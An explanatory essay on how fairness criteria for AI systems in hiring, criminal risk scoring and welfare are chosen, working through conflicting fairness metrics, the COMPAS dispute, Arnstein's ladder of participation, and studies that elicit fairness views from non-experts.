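# Stakeholder participation in deciding what fairness means for an AI system, and the limits of consultation

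## What has to be decided before an AI system can be called fair, and what does it mean to take part?

Organisations use AI systems to rank job applicants, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend and select benefit claims for fraud checks. Such a system can serve one group worse than another, and researchers have proposed dozens of ways to measure whether it does. Many of these measures conflict, so a system that passes one will fail another. An organisation that wants a fair system therefore has to choose among them. Stakeholder participation means giving other people a part in that choice, including those the system will affect.

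A stakeholder is anyone who builds, buys, uses or is affected by a system. Affected people are the stakeholders the system makes or informs decisions about, such as job seekers and defendants. The developer builds the system, and the deployer, such as an employer or a court, uses it on people. Participation is any arrangement that lets stakeholders influence decisions about the system, from a questionnaire to a board seat with a veto.

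The central decision is which fairness criterion to use, meaning the stated condition that a system must meet to count as fair. A usable criterion specifies the groups to compare, the measure and the permitted gap. "Treat men and women equally" is too vague to check, but a system can be checked against "women's selection rate must be at least 90% of men's." The ratio of those two rates is the criterion's fairness metric, the formula that measures how far the system departs from one idea of fairness.

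### Thirty offers and 75 qualified applicants

Suppose an employer has 30 jobs to fill. Group A has 100 applicants, of whom 60 are qualified, and group B has 50, of whom 15 are qualified. Suppose, unrealistically, that the employer can tell exactly who is qualified and makes offers only to them. Here are three ways to divide the offers.

| Offers to A and B | What is equal | Selection rates | Chance for a qualified applicant | Lower selection rate ÷ higher |
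|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 15 | Number of offers | 15% and 30% | 25% and 100% | 0.5 |
| 20 and 10 | Selection rate | 20% and 20% | 33% and 67% | 1.0 |
| 24 and 6 | Chance for the qualified | 24% and 12% | 40% and 40% | 0.5 |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, where the selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The 20–10 split satisfies it. Equal opportunity requires that qualified members of each group have an equal chance of the favourable decision, which here means a 24–6 split. No split satisfies both conditions. Even with no error or guesswork in the example, the choice of condition changes who gets four of the jobs, because 60% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified.

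A qualified member of group A has a good complaint against the 20–10 split, because they have a one in three chance of being hired while an equally capable member of group B has a two in three chance. The complaint rests on individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive similar decisions. A lottery among all 75 qualified applicants would answer it, and would on average hire 24 people from group A and 6 from group B. Group B's reply, which arithmetic can't settle, is about why only 15 of its members counted as qualified. If its members went to worse schools, or if the employer's test of qualification rewards experience that group A tends to have, then a rule that considers only qualified applicants carries that disadvantage into hiring.

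Since 1978, American regulators have used a four-fifths rule of thumb, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The employer may then have to show that its procedure measures something the job requires. The 24–6 split fails, with a ratio of 0.5, and so does 15–15, where group A has the lower rate. If the employer fills all 30 jobs, only 19–11, 20–10 and 21–9 pass. An employer that gives every qualified applicant the same chance may therefore have to justify its procedure.

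The four-fifths guideline is a policy choice, though for nearly fifty years it could pass for a technical constant, and it is now in dispute. It belongs to the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that their framework is inconsistent with Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. Its agenda projected final action for November 2026 and effect from January 2027, though it had issued no final rule when the National Law Review described the plan. The statute is separate from the guidelines, and Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving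 Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Act's disparate-impact provisions protect qualified workers from unfair barriers, including ones that AI creates.

### When predictions contain errors

Employers don't know for certain who is qualified, and courts don't know who will reoffend, so systems that predict these things make mistakes. Four counts describe how such a system performs for any group. In hiring, true positives (TP) are qualified people who get an offer, and false negatives (FN) are qualified people who don't. False positives (FP) are unqualified people who get an offer, and true negatives (TN) are unqualified people who don't. The main fairness metrics compare ratios of these counts between groups.

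| Condition | What must be equal across groups | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ (TP + FP + FN + TN) |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate (TPR) | TP ÷ (TP + FN) |
| Equalized odds | TPR and false positive rate (FPR) | TP ÷ (TP + FN) and FP ÷ (FP + TN) |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) |

The all-knowing employer made offers only to qualified people, so all three splits satisfied predictive parity, and the 24–6 split also satisfied equalized odds. When an employer makes errors, the two criteria can conflict.

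The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been scored high-risk. This error is called a false positive, and it harms the defendant. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that is equally reliable for both cannot also have the same error rates for both.

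The proof is short. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that actually reoffends. In a group of N people, correct flags number TPR × p × N and false flags number FPR × (1 − p) × N. The PPV fixes the ratio of false flags to correct ones at (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Put these together and N drops out:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate (TPR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, a tool might have a PPV and TPR of 0.7 in two groups of 1,000 defendants, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 350 of them and 150 of the 500 who don't, a false positive rate of 30%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 210 of them and 90 of the 700 who don't, a false positive rate of about 13%.

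A court can change the form this disparity takes but can't eliminate it. If it requires a 30% false positive rate in both groups and leaves the true positive rates alone, the group with the lower base rate will have 210 false flags and 210 correct ones. A flagged person in that group will then have a 50% chance of reoffending, compared with 70% in the other group. If the court instead keeps flags equally reliable and lowers the false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate to 13%, the tool will flag only 30% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 70% in the other.

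In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Some critics of ProPublica had objected that its cut-off for "high risk", a score above 4 out of 10, was too low, but the imbalance remained when the cut-off was 7. Chouldechova also reports a parallel result by Kleinberg and colleagues about calibration, which requires each score to carry the same probability of reoffending in every group. They found that calibration conflicts with requiring both that reoffenders have the same average score in the two groups and that non-reoffenders do too.

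The conflict would disappear if the groups had equal base rates or the tool produced no false positives. Better software narrows the gap between the groups' false positive rates but does not close it. Someone has to choose which disparity to accept, and that choice is hardly a statistical one. Chouldechova, for instance, finds demographic parity well suited to employment but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

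### The choices around the metric

The choice of metric may not be the most consequential decision. The conflict in the hiring example depended on group B having 15 qualified people. Suppose the employer replaces a degree requirement with a practical test, and 30 of group B's applicants pass while group A's count stays at 60. Selecting 20 people from group A and 10 from group B now gives both groups the same selection rate and every qualified applicant a one-in-three chance. Demographic parity and equal opportunity no longer conflict, although neither metric has changed. Whoever picks the outcome to predict, whether a degree, a manager's rating or a year in post, strongly influences how much conflict remains.

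Someone also has to decide which input features the system can use. A gap in employment may help predict who stays in a job, but it may also stand in for having had children. Another decision is which groups to compare. The Broward County records listed six racial groups, and Chouldechova compared the largest two, which covered 85% of the people. That is sensible for a proof, but an employer who compares women with men and group B with group A can still miss that the women in group B get almost nothing. Which error is more harmful depends on what the score triggers. A high-risk flag harms the person flagged if it leads to detention, but may be welcome if it leads to extra support.

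Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that how large a gap between groups to permit is a question of values that needs open political argument. Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on algorithmic fairness and came away disillusioned, thinks that metrics are useful as diagnostics at best, and that the attention to group disparities has crowded out other injustices, such as the lack of any right to an explanation or an appeal. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. A smaller gap between groups would have done little for a family that had no effective way to contest the accusation.

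The other neglected decision is whether to use the system at all. In Narayanan's hypothetical, ProPublica finds no racial disparity in COMPAS, but people could still object to jailing anyone for what they might do. In hiring, there is a more basic doubt about whether the products predict job performance. Vendors advertise their bias audits but, as far as Narayanan knows, have not allowed independent tests of this. When outside testers digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to a candidate's video, one product scored the same performance much higher.

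The example of the 30 offers shows how little a bias audit may catch. If the employer draws names from a hat, group A gets 20 offers on average and group B gets 10. In each group, 20% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified applicants get offers. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all hold, yet half of the people hired can't do the job. Only predictive parity fails, because 60% of group A's hires are qualified and 30% of group B's. Metrics can still be useful. Narayanan grants that public scrutiny of disparities has forced some repairs, such as when Amazon scrapped a résumé screener with a gender bias. But people who are allowed to discuss only the metric are discussing a small part of what makes the system fair or unfair.

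Developers seem to make most of these choices at present. Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, interviewed 11 practitioners who had worked on algorithms in the Dutch public sector, ten of them in social security. Developers had the most prominent role in most tasks and phases, and often advised on subjects they had not mastered. Policy-makers and end users often lacked the skills to interpret a system's limits and relied on the developers. Citizens were absent throughout. The sample is small and from one country, and the interviews dealt with communication among insiders, so they would probably have missed a protest or a lawsuit. They still suggest that this imbalance can arise without anyone planning it, because technical people are present when value questions come up and end up deciding them.

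Some decisions are outside the developers' control. Several public-sector interviewees told Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, that legislation had mandated the use of risk assessment tools, so stakeholders could influence only how the tools were used. In hiring, an employer that buys a finished product accepts many of the vendor's choices. Job seekers usually encounter the system after others have made all the decisions.

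### Degrees of taking part

The word "participation" doesn't show whether the participants could change anything. The standard tool for making that distinction is Arnstein's 1969 *Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which sorts the ways American cities involved poor residents in federal programmes by how much power the residents had over the result. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to one of those programmes, Model Cities, and had a low opinion of what happened there. The ladder has eight rungs in three bands. The last column below gives the equivalent of each rung in hiring.

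| Rung | Band | What happens | A hiring equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Officials use a committee to win support | Job seekers lend their names to a panel that never discusses the system |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Organisers try to "cure" the participants | Rejected applicants get coaching in how to please the software |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Information flows one way | A notice says that AI will score the application |
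| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials invite opinions and promise nothing | Applicants fill in a survey about fair selection |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Citizens advise; officials decide | Two job seekers sit on an advisory board |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Both sides share decisions under agreed rules | Employer and worker representatives must agree on the criterion |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Citizens hold a majority or a veto | Worker representatives can block the system |
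| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Citizens run the programme | A job seekers' cooperative commissions and runs its own system |

In consultation, an organisation asks for views but keeps the decision for itself. This describes the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder and, strictly, the fifth too, because a placated board can advise indefinitely without deciding anything. Arnstein allowed that consultation can be a legitimate step, but called it a sham when used alone. At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against each part of a funding proposal that the residents had not helped write. An observer compared it to asking who favours motherhood. Surveys had the subtler defect that respondents might not know what they could ask for. Poor mothers kept telling interviewers that they most wanted small playgrounds, and Arnstein suspected that they asked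 for something small because they thought they might get it. Nobody had told them that free prepaid health insurance was possible. A survey that lets job seekers choose among three fairness metrics but not reject the software has the same flaw.

Higher up, the difference lies in rules and money. Residents in Philadelphia threatened to protest against the city's grant application, rewrote the section on their own role, and won five of eleven seats on the policy committee. They also got more than $20,000 a month to pay their own organisers and planners. The city had to negotiate any differences with them before submitting a plan, although the city council kept the final veto.

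Co-design, in which stakeholders and developers work out parts of a system together, counts as partnership on Arnstein's ladder only if the developers can't overrule the result. Otherwise it is a long consultation. Writers on AI governance have mostly adopted the ladder with small changes. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys and one-off consultations on the middle, tokenistic rungs. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reduce the rungs to four modes (consult, include, collaborate, own) and also ask which decisions are open to participants, which the ladder leaves out. Their review of 80 projects found mostly consultation. The added question matters because the same people can be on different rungs for different decisions. A union might negotiate the permitted gap as a full partner, have no say over the input features, and learn from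 a notice that the employer has bought the system.

Arnstein knew that the ladder was crude. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. The ladder also measures only power, and participation on a low rung can still improve a decision. In one example that Arnstein classes as consultation, planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to replace the education programme with new credit institutions.

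### Why ask affected people at all?

Denver illustrates one of three usual reasons for participation, which is that affected people know things that experts miss. The other two are that participation makes a decision more legitimate and that people have a right to a say in what affects them. Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues, in *Rationales for public participation in environmental policy and governance*, call these the substantive, instrumental and normative rationales.

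Knowledge in this sense includes values. Fiorino, in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, reports Brooks's argument that facts and values are inseparable in technical disputes of this type, so experts have to estimate the consequences and lay people have to take part to represent society's values to them. The COMPAS dispute fits that description closely. A statistician can work out the burden each fairness criterion would place on each group, but has no special authority on who should bear it.

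"Legitimacy" has two different meanings here. In the instrumental rationale it means acceptance. People who took part will object less, so the organisation gets its project through, and only the details are open to discussion, not the goals. *The Right to AI* (2025) uses the word for something closer to entitlement. It argues that systems that shape access to loans and university places exercise power over the public, and that democratic principle gives citizens a right to deliberate on data use, the algorithms' aims and redress. One objection is that being affected by a decision does not always entitle someone to a say in it. A losing bidder has no claim to redesign the auction, and a private employer is not a state. The argument for a right to deliberate is stronger where people can't go elsewhere, as with defendants, or with job seekers in a trade where most employers buy from the same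 vendor.

Wesselink and colleagues think that the three reasons, which organisers often present together, can diverge because each means inviting different people. An employer that wants better knowledge would invite recruiters and rejected applicants who have something to add. An employer that wants acceptance would invite whoever could block the system, perhaps a union. If the reason is a right to a say, everyone with a stake belongs in the process at every stage, whether or not they know anything useful or could cause trouble.

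Organisers report mostly practical motives. All 80 AI projects in the 2023 review by Delgado and colleagues aimed to improve the user experience, and 52 aimed to bring the system closer to stakeholders' preferences and values. Outside AI, Wesselink and colleagues cite a survey of England's 150 highway authorities, of which 71% replied. The main motives for involving the public were instrumental, and the normative motive was mostly absent. In their own 43 interviews with environmental professionals in 11 European countries, Wesselink and colleagues found another motive, which they call legalistic, where an organisation holds a participation process because a rule requires one. Where that is the only motive, they expect the process to be a formality and its results to go unused.

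## How can people without technical training state a fairness criterion?

An organisation that invites job seekers or defendants to help choose a fairness criterion has to ask them something they can answer. Most people would not understand a question about whether they prefer equalized odds or predictive parity. If they are simply asked what would be fair, programmers cannot check a system against their answers. Researchers use four main methods to avoid both problems. These methods get people either to state their criterion or to reveal it through their choices.

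| Method | What the participant sees | What researchers record | What they infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a metric | Several metrics, explained in words and pictures | The chosen metric, often with groups and a permitted gap | Very little, since the choice is the criterion |
| Judging individual decisions | One person's details and the system's decision | "Fair", "unfair" or a corrected decision | The metric that best fits the verdicts |
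| Comparing systems or outcomes | Two systems' results, or two possible decisions in one case | Which one the participant prefers | The weights that would produce those preferences |
| Building a criterion | The system's input features and the parts of a rule | A rule in the participant's terms | Little, though someone may have to translate it into code |

Methods that require less of participants leave more for researchers to infer and make wrong inferences harder for participants to notice.

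### Choosing from explained metrics

The direct method works only if people understand the options. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann et al., 2020) tested this in early 2020 with an online survey of 349 American adults. Each participant read about a hiring manager who had to follow one of four rules: demographic parity, equalized odds, or either half of equalized odds. The paper calls both halves equal opportunity. One half equalizes the share of unqualified applicants who get offers, and the other equalizes the share of qualified applicants who don't. Participants then answered nine questions that tested whether they could apply their rule.

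The average score was 53%, after the researchers dropped questions that didn't fit with the rest. Seven of the nine questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would have produced a score near 50%. Scores were 8 percentage points lower for equalized odds than for demographic parity, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Scores for the rule about qualified applicants who miss out were 11 points lower than for demographic parity, which was a significant difference.

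That rule is arithmetically the same as the usual form of equal opportunity. If 40% of the qualified applicants in each group get offers, then 60% in each group don't. Saha's team described the rule using the 60%, and several participants wrote that they couldn't see why any qualified people were going without offers. Describing it using the 40% might have worked better, but nobody in the study saw that version. The score for this rule was based on only four questions, compared with eight for equalized odds, so I wouldn't rely on the exact size of the drop.

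People who understood their rule less well objected to it less. The correlation was weak (−0.11), but it is a reason not to treat a favourable poll as consent. Asking people whether they understood the rule would not help, because their confidence was unrelated to their comprehension scores in this survey.

A 16-minute online survey gives people little time to learn what equalized odds means. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) at the University of Glasgow and Fujitsu instead met individually with people who had no AI training, for nearly two hours each. Participants examined a model that rated loan applicants as good or bad credit risks, using a German dataset with 20 features per applicant. They first picked and ranked the features on which the model should not discriminate. They then matched each feature to one of eight metrics, or described their own, and set the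 most unfairness they would accept. Finally, they could change their ranking. For each metric, the software provided a plain definition, a chart, the calculation, the individual applicants behind the numbers, and the metric's strengths and limits.

The researchers recruited 30 people and analysed the choices of 26. They left out the other four, who judged the model by which facts it used, because the task didn't allow for that. The 26 chose six features each on average. Gender and foreign-worker status got 21 votes each and age got 20. AI researchers who use this dataset usually consider only those three, but 15 participants also wanted to protect people according to whether they had registered a telephone, 12 chose the number of dependants and 10 chose the purpose of the loan. Only the amount of credit requested got no votes.

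Their metrics were just as varied. Of the 128 pairings of a feature with a metric, 31 used counterfactual fairness, which requires the decision to stay the same when only that feature changes. Another 28 used custom metrics, mostly combinations of existing ones, and 20 used equal opportunity. None used demographic parity, which is among the metrics experts use most. Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features. One wanted similar applicants to get similar ratings whatever their credit history, equal opportunity for foreign workers, and, for gender, equal approval rates among applicants who were alike in some relevant respect, such as the size of the loan. Applying one metric to every feature, as engineers commonly do, can't meet all three of these requests.

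Participants set thresholds from 0% to 100%, but most were below 6%. The average for equalized odds between foreign and other workers was 3.2%. The four-fifths rule of thumb is far looser, though not strictly comparable. A threshold as strict as 3.2% is also hard to check. The model's test data covered 200 applicants. If they were split into two equal groups and the model's long-run approval rate was 70% for both, chance alone would produce a gap above 3.2 percentage points about three times in five. A deployer would need far more data to tell whether a system met such a threshold.

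Nine participants said the metrics took considerable time and effort to understand, and the software scored 61.83 out of 100 for usability, a little below the usual benchmark of 68. The researchers concluded that all the participants had understood the metrics, but they based this on the participants' reasoning aloud and did not test comprehension separately.

### Judging individual decisions

Participants can also judge individual cases instead of choosing a metric. They see one applicant's details and the system's decision, then say whether the decision was fair or correct it. After enough of these judgments, software searches for the metric that fits them best. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* that this confines people's values to the metrics the researchers already had in mind.

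This method has a deeper difficulty, which Flanigan and Si (2026) analyse in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* for a close relative, in which the participant chooses between two possible decisions in a single case. (WeBuildAI, a project on allocating food donations, is a well-known example.) Suppose the employer with 30 offers has one left to make and two qualified applicants, one from each group. A participant who wants qualified people in both groups to have the same chance needs the final split to be 24–6. If the split so far is 24–5, the last offer should go to group B, and if it is 23–6, to group A. Without knowing the split so far, the participant can only guess, and the researcher will read the guess as a view about the two applicants. Flanigan and Si call such aims inseparable, because what they imply in one case depends on the decisions in others. They prove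 that the most strongly inseparable aims cannot be detected from comparisons of this kind, however many the researcher collects. Demographic parity and equal opportunity are both conditions on the whole set of decisions, so judging cases one by one is a bad way to find out whether people want them.

Flanigan and Si are also concerned about people who can't decide. Someone who wants a runaway trolley to spare as many people as possible, and also to spare their mother, may have no considered answer when these conflict. If they are forced to choose, they may answer arbitrarily. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

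### Comparing whole systems

Showing the results of a whole system puts the gap between groups back on the screen. This is the approach of metric elicitation, which Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, introduced on the grounds that people are often inaccurate when they have to put an absolute value on something. Choosing the better of two systems is easier. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extended it to fairness by assuming that a person ranks systems by a cost:

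cost = (1 − λ) × errors + λ × unfairness

"Errors" is a weighted sum of the system's different kinds of mistakes, and "unfairness" is a weighted sum of the gaps between groups' error rates. The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much unfairness counts relative to errors. People don't have to supply any numbers for the procedure to find the weights and λ.

This simplified run estimates only λ. A job seeker compares pairs of hiring tools. Each tool makes some number of wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants and leaves some gap, in percentage points, between the two groups' chances of an offer if qualified. In every pair, the tool with the smaller gap makes more mistakes, so choosing it means accepting a certain number of extra wrong decisions for each point the gap narrows. The researcher starts by assuming that the most the job seeker would accept is between 0 and 8 extra wrong decisions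 per point. Her true limit is 4.6, though neither of them knows it.

| Question | Tool with fewer errors | Tool with smaller gap | Price per point | She picks | Her limit is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 wrong, 10-point gap | 125 wrong, 6-point gap | 4 | Smaller gap | 4 and 8 |
| 2 | 125 wrong, 6-point gap | 149 wrong, 2-point gap | 6 | Fewer errors | 4 and 6 |
| 3 | 116 wrong, 8-point gap | 136 wrong, 4-point gap | 5 | Fewer errors | 4 and 5 |
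| 4 | 116 wrong, 8-point gap | 125 wrong, 6-point gap | 4.5 | Smaller gap | 4.5 and 5 |

Each answer halves the range, so four answers shrink it to a sixteenth of its original width. The middle of the remaining range is a limit of 4.75, which corresponds to a λ of 4.75 ÷ 5.75, or about 0.83 in these units. The researcher can use this λ to rank tools she has never seen. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) gives the equivalent result for the basic method without fairness, where each set of weights corresponds to one cut-off score, so finding the cut-off a person likes best reveals the weights.

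The method is fast because it treats every answer as correct. If she had mistakenly picked the tool with fewer errors on the first question, the range would have become 0 to 4, and no later answer could have brought 4.6 back into it. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns more generally that when a method chooses each question based on earlier answers, how well it works depends on the assumed form of people's preferences and on how much their answers vary. Mistakes are most likely when the options are close, as in question 4, where she finds one tool only marginally better. A "can't decide" button would help. If she pressed it on question 4 because the tools seemed equally good, the researcher would learn that her limit is close to 4.5.

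The full procedure first compares systems that treat the groups identically, to learn how the person weighs one kind of error against another. It then gives everyone in one group the same decision and varies the treatment of the other, to find the weights on the gaps. To find λ, it compares systems that decide at random for every group but one. These comparisons isolate each quantity, but a defendant might reasonably refuse to choose between two courts that both decide at random for Black defendants. By Hiranandani and colleagues' formula, even two groups and two possible decisions require several hundred comparisons at the precision they used. Their respondents were simulated, with randomly generated preferences, so the results don't show whether real people would lose interest before the end.

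Hiranandani's thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), reports a small trial with real people, but without the fairness part. Ten people with university experience of machine learning or biomedical research compared cancer-detection systems, shown as charts of correct and mistaken results for 100 patients. The weights recovered from their choices implied that a missed cancer was anywhere from about 2 to about 31 times as bad as a false alarm. Each person's weights correctly predicted between 73% and 100% of their choices on 15 further pairs. That accuracy is hard to judge because the trial had no simpler method for comparison. Most of the ten said they tended to pick the system that missed fewer cancers, and a prediction based on that alone might have done nearly as well. The best evidence for the method is that all ten could choose between charts,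 though none could say with confidence how many times worse a missed cancer was.

Metric elicitation can also run without users' knowledge. The 2018 and 2020 papers both suggest that a company could show different systems to different users and treat their behaviour as an answer about which system they prefer. Their behaviour may reveal a preference, but people who don't know they are being asked are not taking part in a decision.

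### Building a criterion

All three methods so far start from the researchers' idea of what a criterion looks like, except for the custom option in the 26-person study. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues wanted to see what people would produce with fewer limits. They used the same credit-rating scenario in individual sessions of about 95 minutes with 18 participants who had no AI training. Participants said in their own words what fairness meant to them before seeing cards that explained eight existing metrics. They then used a prototype to turn their ideas into criteria. They could apply an existing metric, combine several, assemble a new one from conditions ("the chance of a good rating, given that..."), or set rules about how the model used each feature. If the prototype couldn't express an idea, the participant explained or sketched it and a researcher coded it during the session. The participant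 then saw whether the model met the criterion.

Most of the 18 participants began with the features and asked which ones could cause harm. Thirteen tried to imagine other people's positions. Five drew on their own disadvantages, including an immigrant who said they had once been rejected for being one. Participants also defined the groups differently from the experts. One wanted to protect applicants under 25 and over 65, whereas the usual practice with credit ratings is to protect only the young.

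Between them they made 47 criteria.

| Type of criterion | Criteria | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing metric | 15 | 8 | Equal opportunity for unskilled workers |
| Combination of existing metrics | 8 | 6 | Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity for gender |
| New measure of outcomes | 6 | 5 | Among bad risks with short loans, foreign and other workers are equally likely to get a good rating |
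| Rule about the use of features | 18 | 12 | Credit history counts most; gender and age count for nothing |

Of the 15 criteria that used an existing metric, 13 concerned features that the law doesn't protect. Most thresholds were between 0% and 20%. Thirteen people also said how to combine their criteria, for example by requiring a certain number to pass.

A system may be unable to meet a criterion that someone can calculate. All eight combinations joined their parts with "and". The gender example requires that changing an applicant's gender never changes the rating and that men and women get good ratings at the same rate. In the hiring example, a lottery among the 75 qualified applicants meets the first condition, because it ignores group membership, but fails the second. The prototype tested each criterion on one existing model, so a participant could learn that this model failed but not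 whether any usable model would pass. Ten of the 18 rules about features simply removed features, but removing gender from a hiring tool does little if gaps in employment still stand in for motherhood. Checking which features counted most was easy because the researchers used a simple model with one weight per feature. More complex models need extra techniques to estimate this.

The participants rated their workload at 7.00 on a scale of 0 to 21, which the researchers call low. That is the average of six ratings, including one for physical demand, which was naturally low. Mental demand averaged 11.89 and effort 10.61, so the overall average understates how hard the task was. The participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a ten-question test afterwards.

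### How much of the answer comes from the question?

The main objection is that people may not already have a fairness criterion when they are asked for one. Their answers depend on the wording, the explanation and how much they understood, so an organisation that controls those things can get the criterion it wants. The usual reply is that the early surveys were short and the tools were poor, and that people can say what they mean when they have better explanations and more time.

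The reply looks mostly right about understanding. Scores of 53% in a 16-minute survey and 89% after a 95-minute session point in the expected direction, but they come from different tests and very different people. Eleven of the 18 Glasgow participants had master's degrees, and Saha and colleagues found that having at least a bachelor's degree added 14 points to the score, compared with not finishing high school. A researcher also sat beside every Glasgow participant, and there was no comparison group without the tool. The session shows that well-educated people can learn this material in an afternoon. It is unknown whether the typical applicant for a warehouse job could do the same, and few employers will pay for 95 minutes of a researcher's time per applicant.

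The reply is much weaker on wording and format, because better tools are themselves formats. The two Glasgow studies, which used the same dataset and similar participants, show how much the format can matter. In the 26-person study, participants judged outcomes. Seven of the 30 recruits said that fairness was about which facts the model should use, and the researchers excluded those views from the analysis. When the second prototype let people make rules about features, 12 of 18 did so, and these rules became the largest category. Demographic parity, which nobody picked in the first study, appeared in several of the combined criteria in the second. The studies were small and had different participants, so some of the change may be chance. But a deployer that had run only the first study could have reported in good faith that the public had no interest in demographic parity and cared mainly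 about outcomes.

The strict thresholds are also suspect. The researchers in the 26-person study asked, "What is the maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept?" and explained that 0% meant a perfectly fair result. Few people will volunteer to accept much unfairness when they aren't told what they would have to give up to avoid it. Some participants did raise their thresholds once they thought about what was practical. Metric elicitation includes a tradeoff in every question, which seems to me an advantage, though none of these studies tried both methods on the same people to see whether their answers agreed.

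People may also answer the same moral question differently from one day to the next. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) challenges the assumption, built into most elicitation methods, that their answers are stable. The setting seems to matter less than one might fear. Saha's team found no difference in responses between scenarios about hiring, employee awards and a student art project. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) compared people's preferences in job, mortgage, insurance and prison scenarios, and found significant differences on only two trade-offs. Both trade-offs were between fairness and privacy, where privacy concerned what an outsider could work out about the system's training data. These results give some hope that lessons from credit rating carry over to hiring, although failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one.

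Elicitation is still useful. In both Glasgow studies, people wanted to protect groups that the law ignores, and they went beyond the ready-made metrics when they had the chance. A deployer should trust the findings that hold when the question format changes. An employer could test this cheaply by asking the same job seekers twice, once with a menu of metrics and once with pairs of tools that show how many extra mistakes come with a smaller gap between groups. Both versions should include "can't decide" and "none of these" as answers. If someone insists on a gap below 3% in the first format but won't accept a single extra mistake to narrow a 10% gap in the second, the employer doesn't yet know what that person thinks is fair.

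## Whose answers should count, and how are conflicting answers combined?

An employer that knows what each person thinks is fair still has to decide whose views to count and how to aggregate them, or combine them into one criterion. The choice of people matters as much as the aggregation rule. Even a representative sample of the public, which seems the safest choice, would consist mostly of people the system will never score.

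For *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants* (2025), Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. They asked most of the participants whether an AI program or a public servant should decide applications for welfare benefits if the AI was faster but wrongly rejected more people.

The first survey covered 987 Americans, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, of whom 20% were claiming benefits. Each saw 36 combinations of speed and error, in which the AI cut an eight-week wait by one to six weeks and made 5% to 30% more false rejections. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half of the claimants and non-claimants answered for themselves, and the rest answered as someone in the other group would. Those who answered for themselves accepted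 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. Claimants were less willing to let the AI decide, and their answers averaged 5.9 points lower than those of non-claimants. In a British survey of 1,462 people, about half of whom claimed a benefit called Universal Credit, the gap was 5.7 points.

These gaps are small compared with the differences between individuals. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, the British answers had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, so one claimant on a panel can't represent the rest. But claimants were on average more reluctant in every combination either survey tested, and a representative sample mostly hides this. Only a fifth of the Americans were claimants, so the overall average was about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 from the claimants'.

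In a third survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. The results suggest that the gap comes from how much each group values speed. Claimants and non-claimants cared about wrongful rejections to a similar degree, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. The non-claimants didn't guess that applicants waiting for money would care less about speed.

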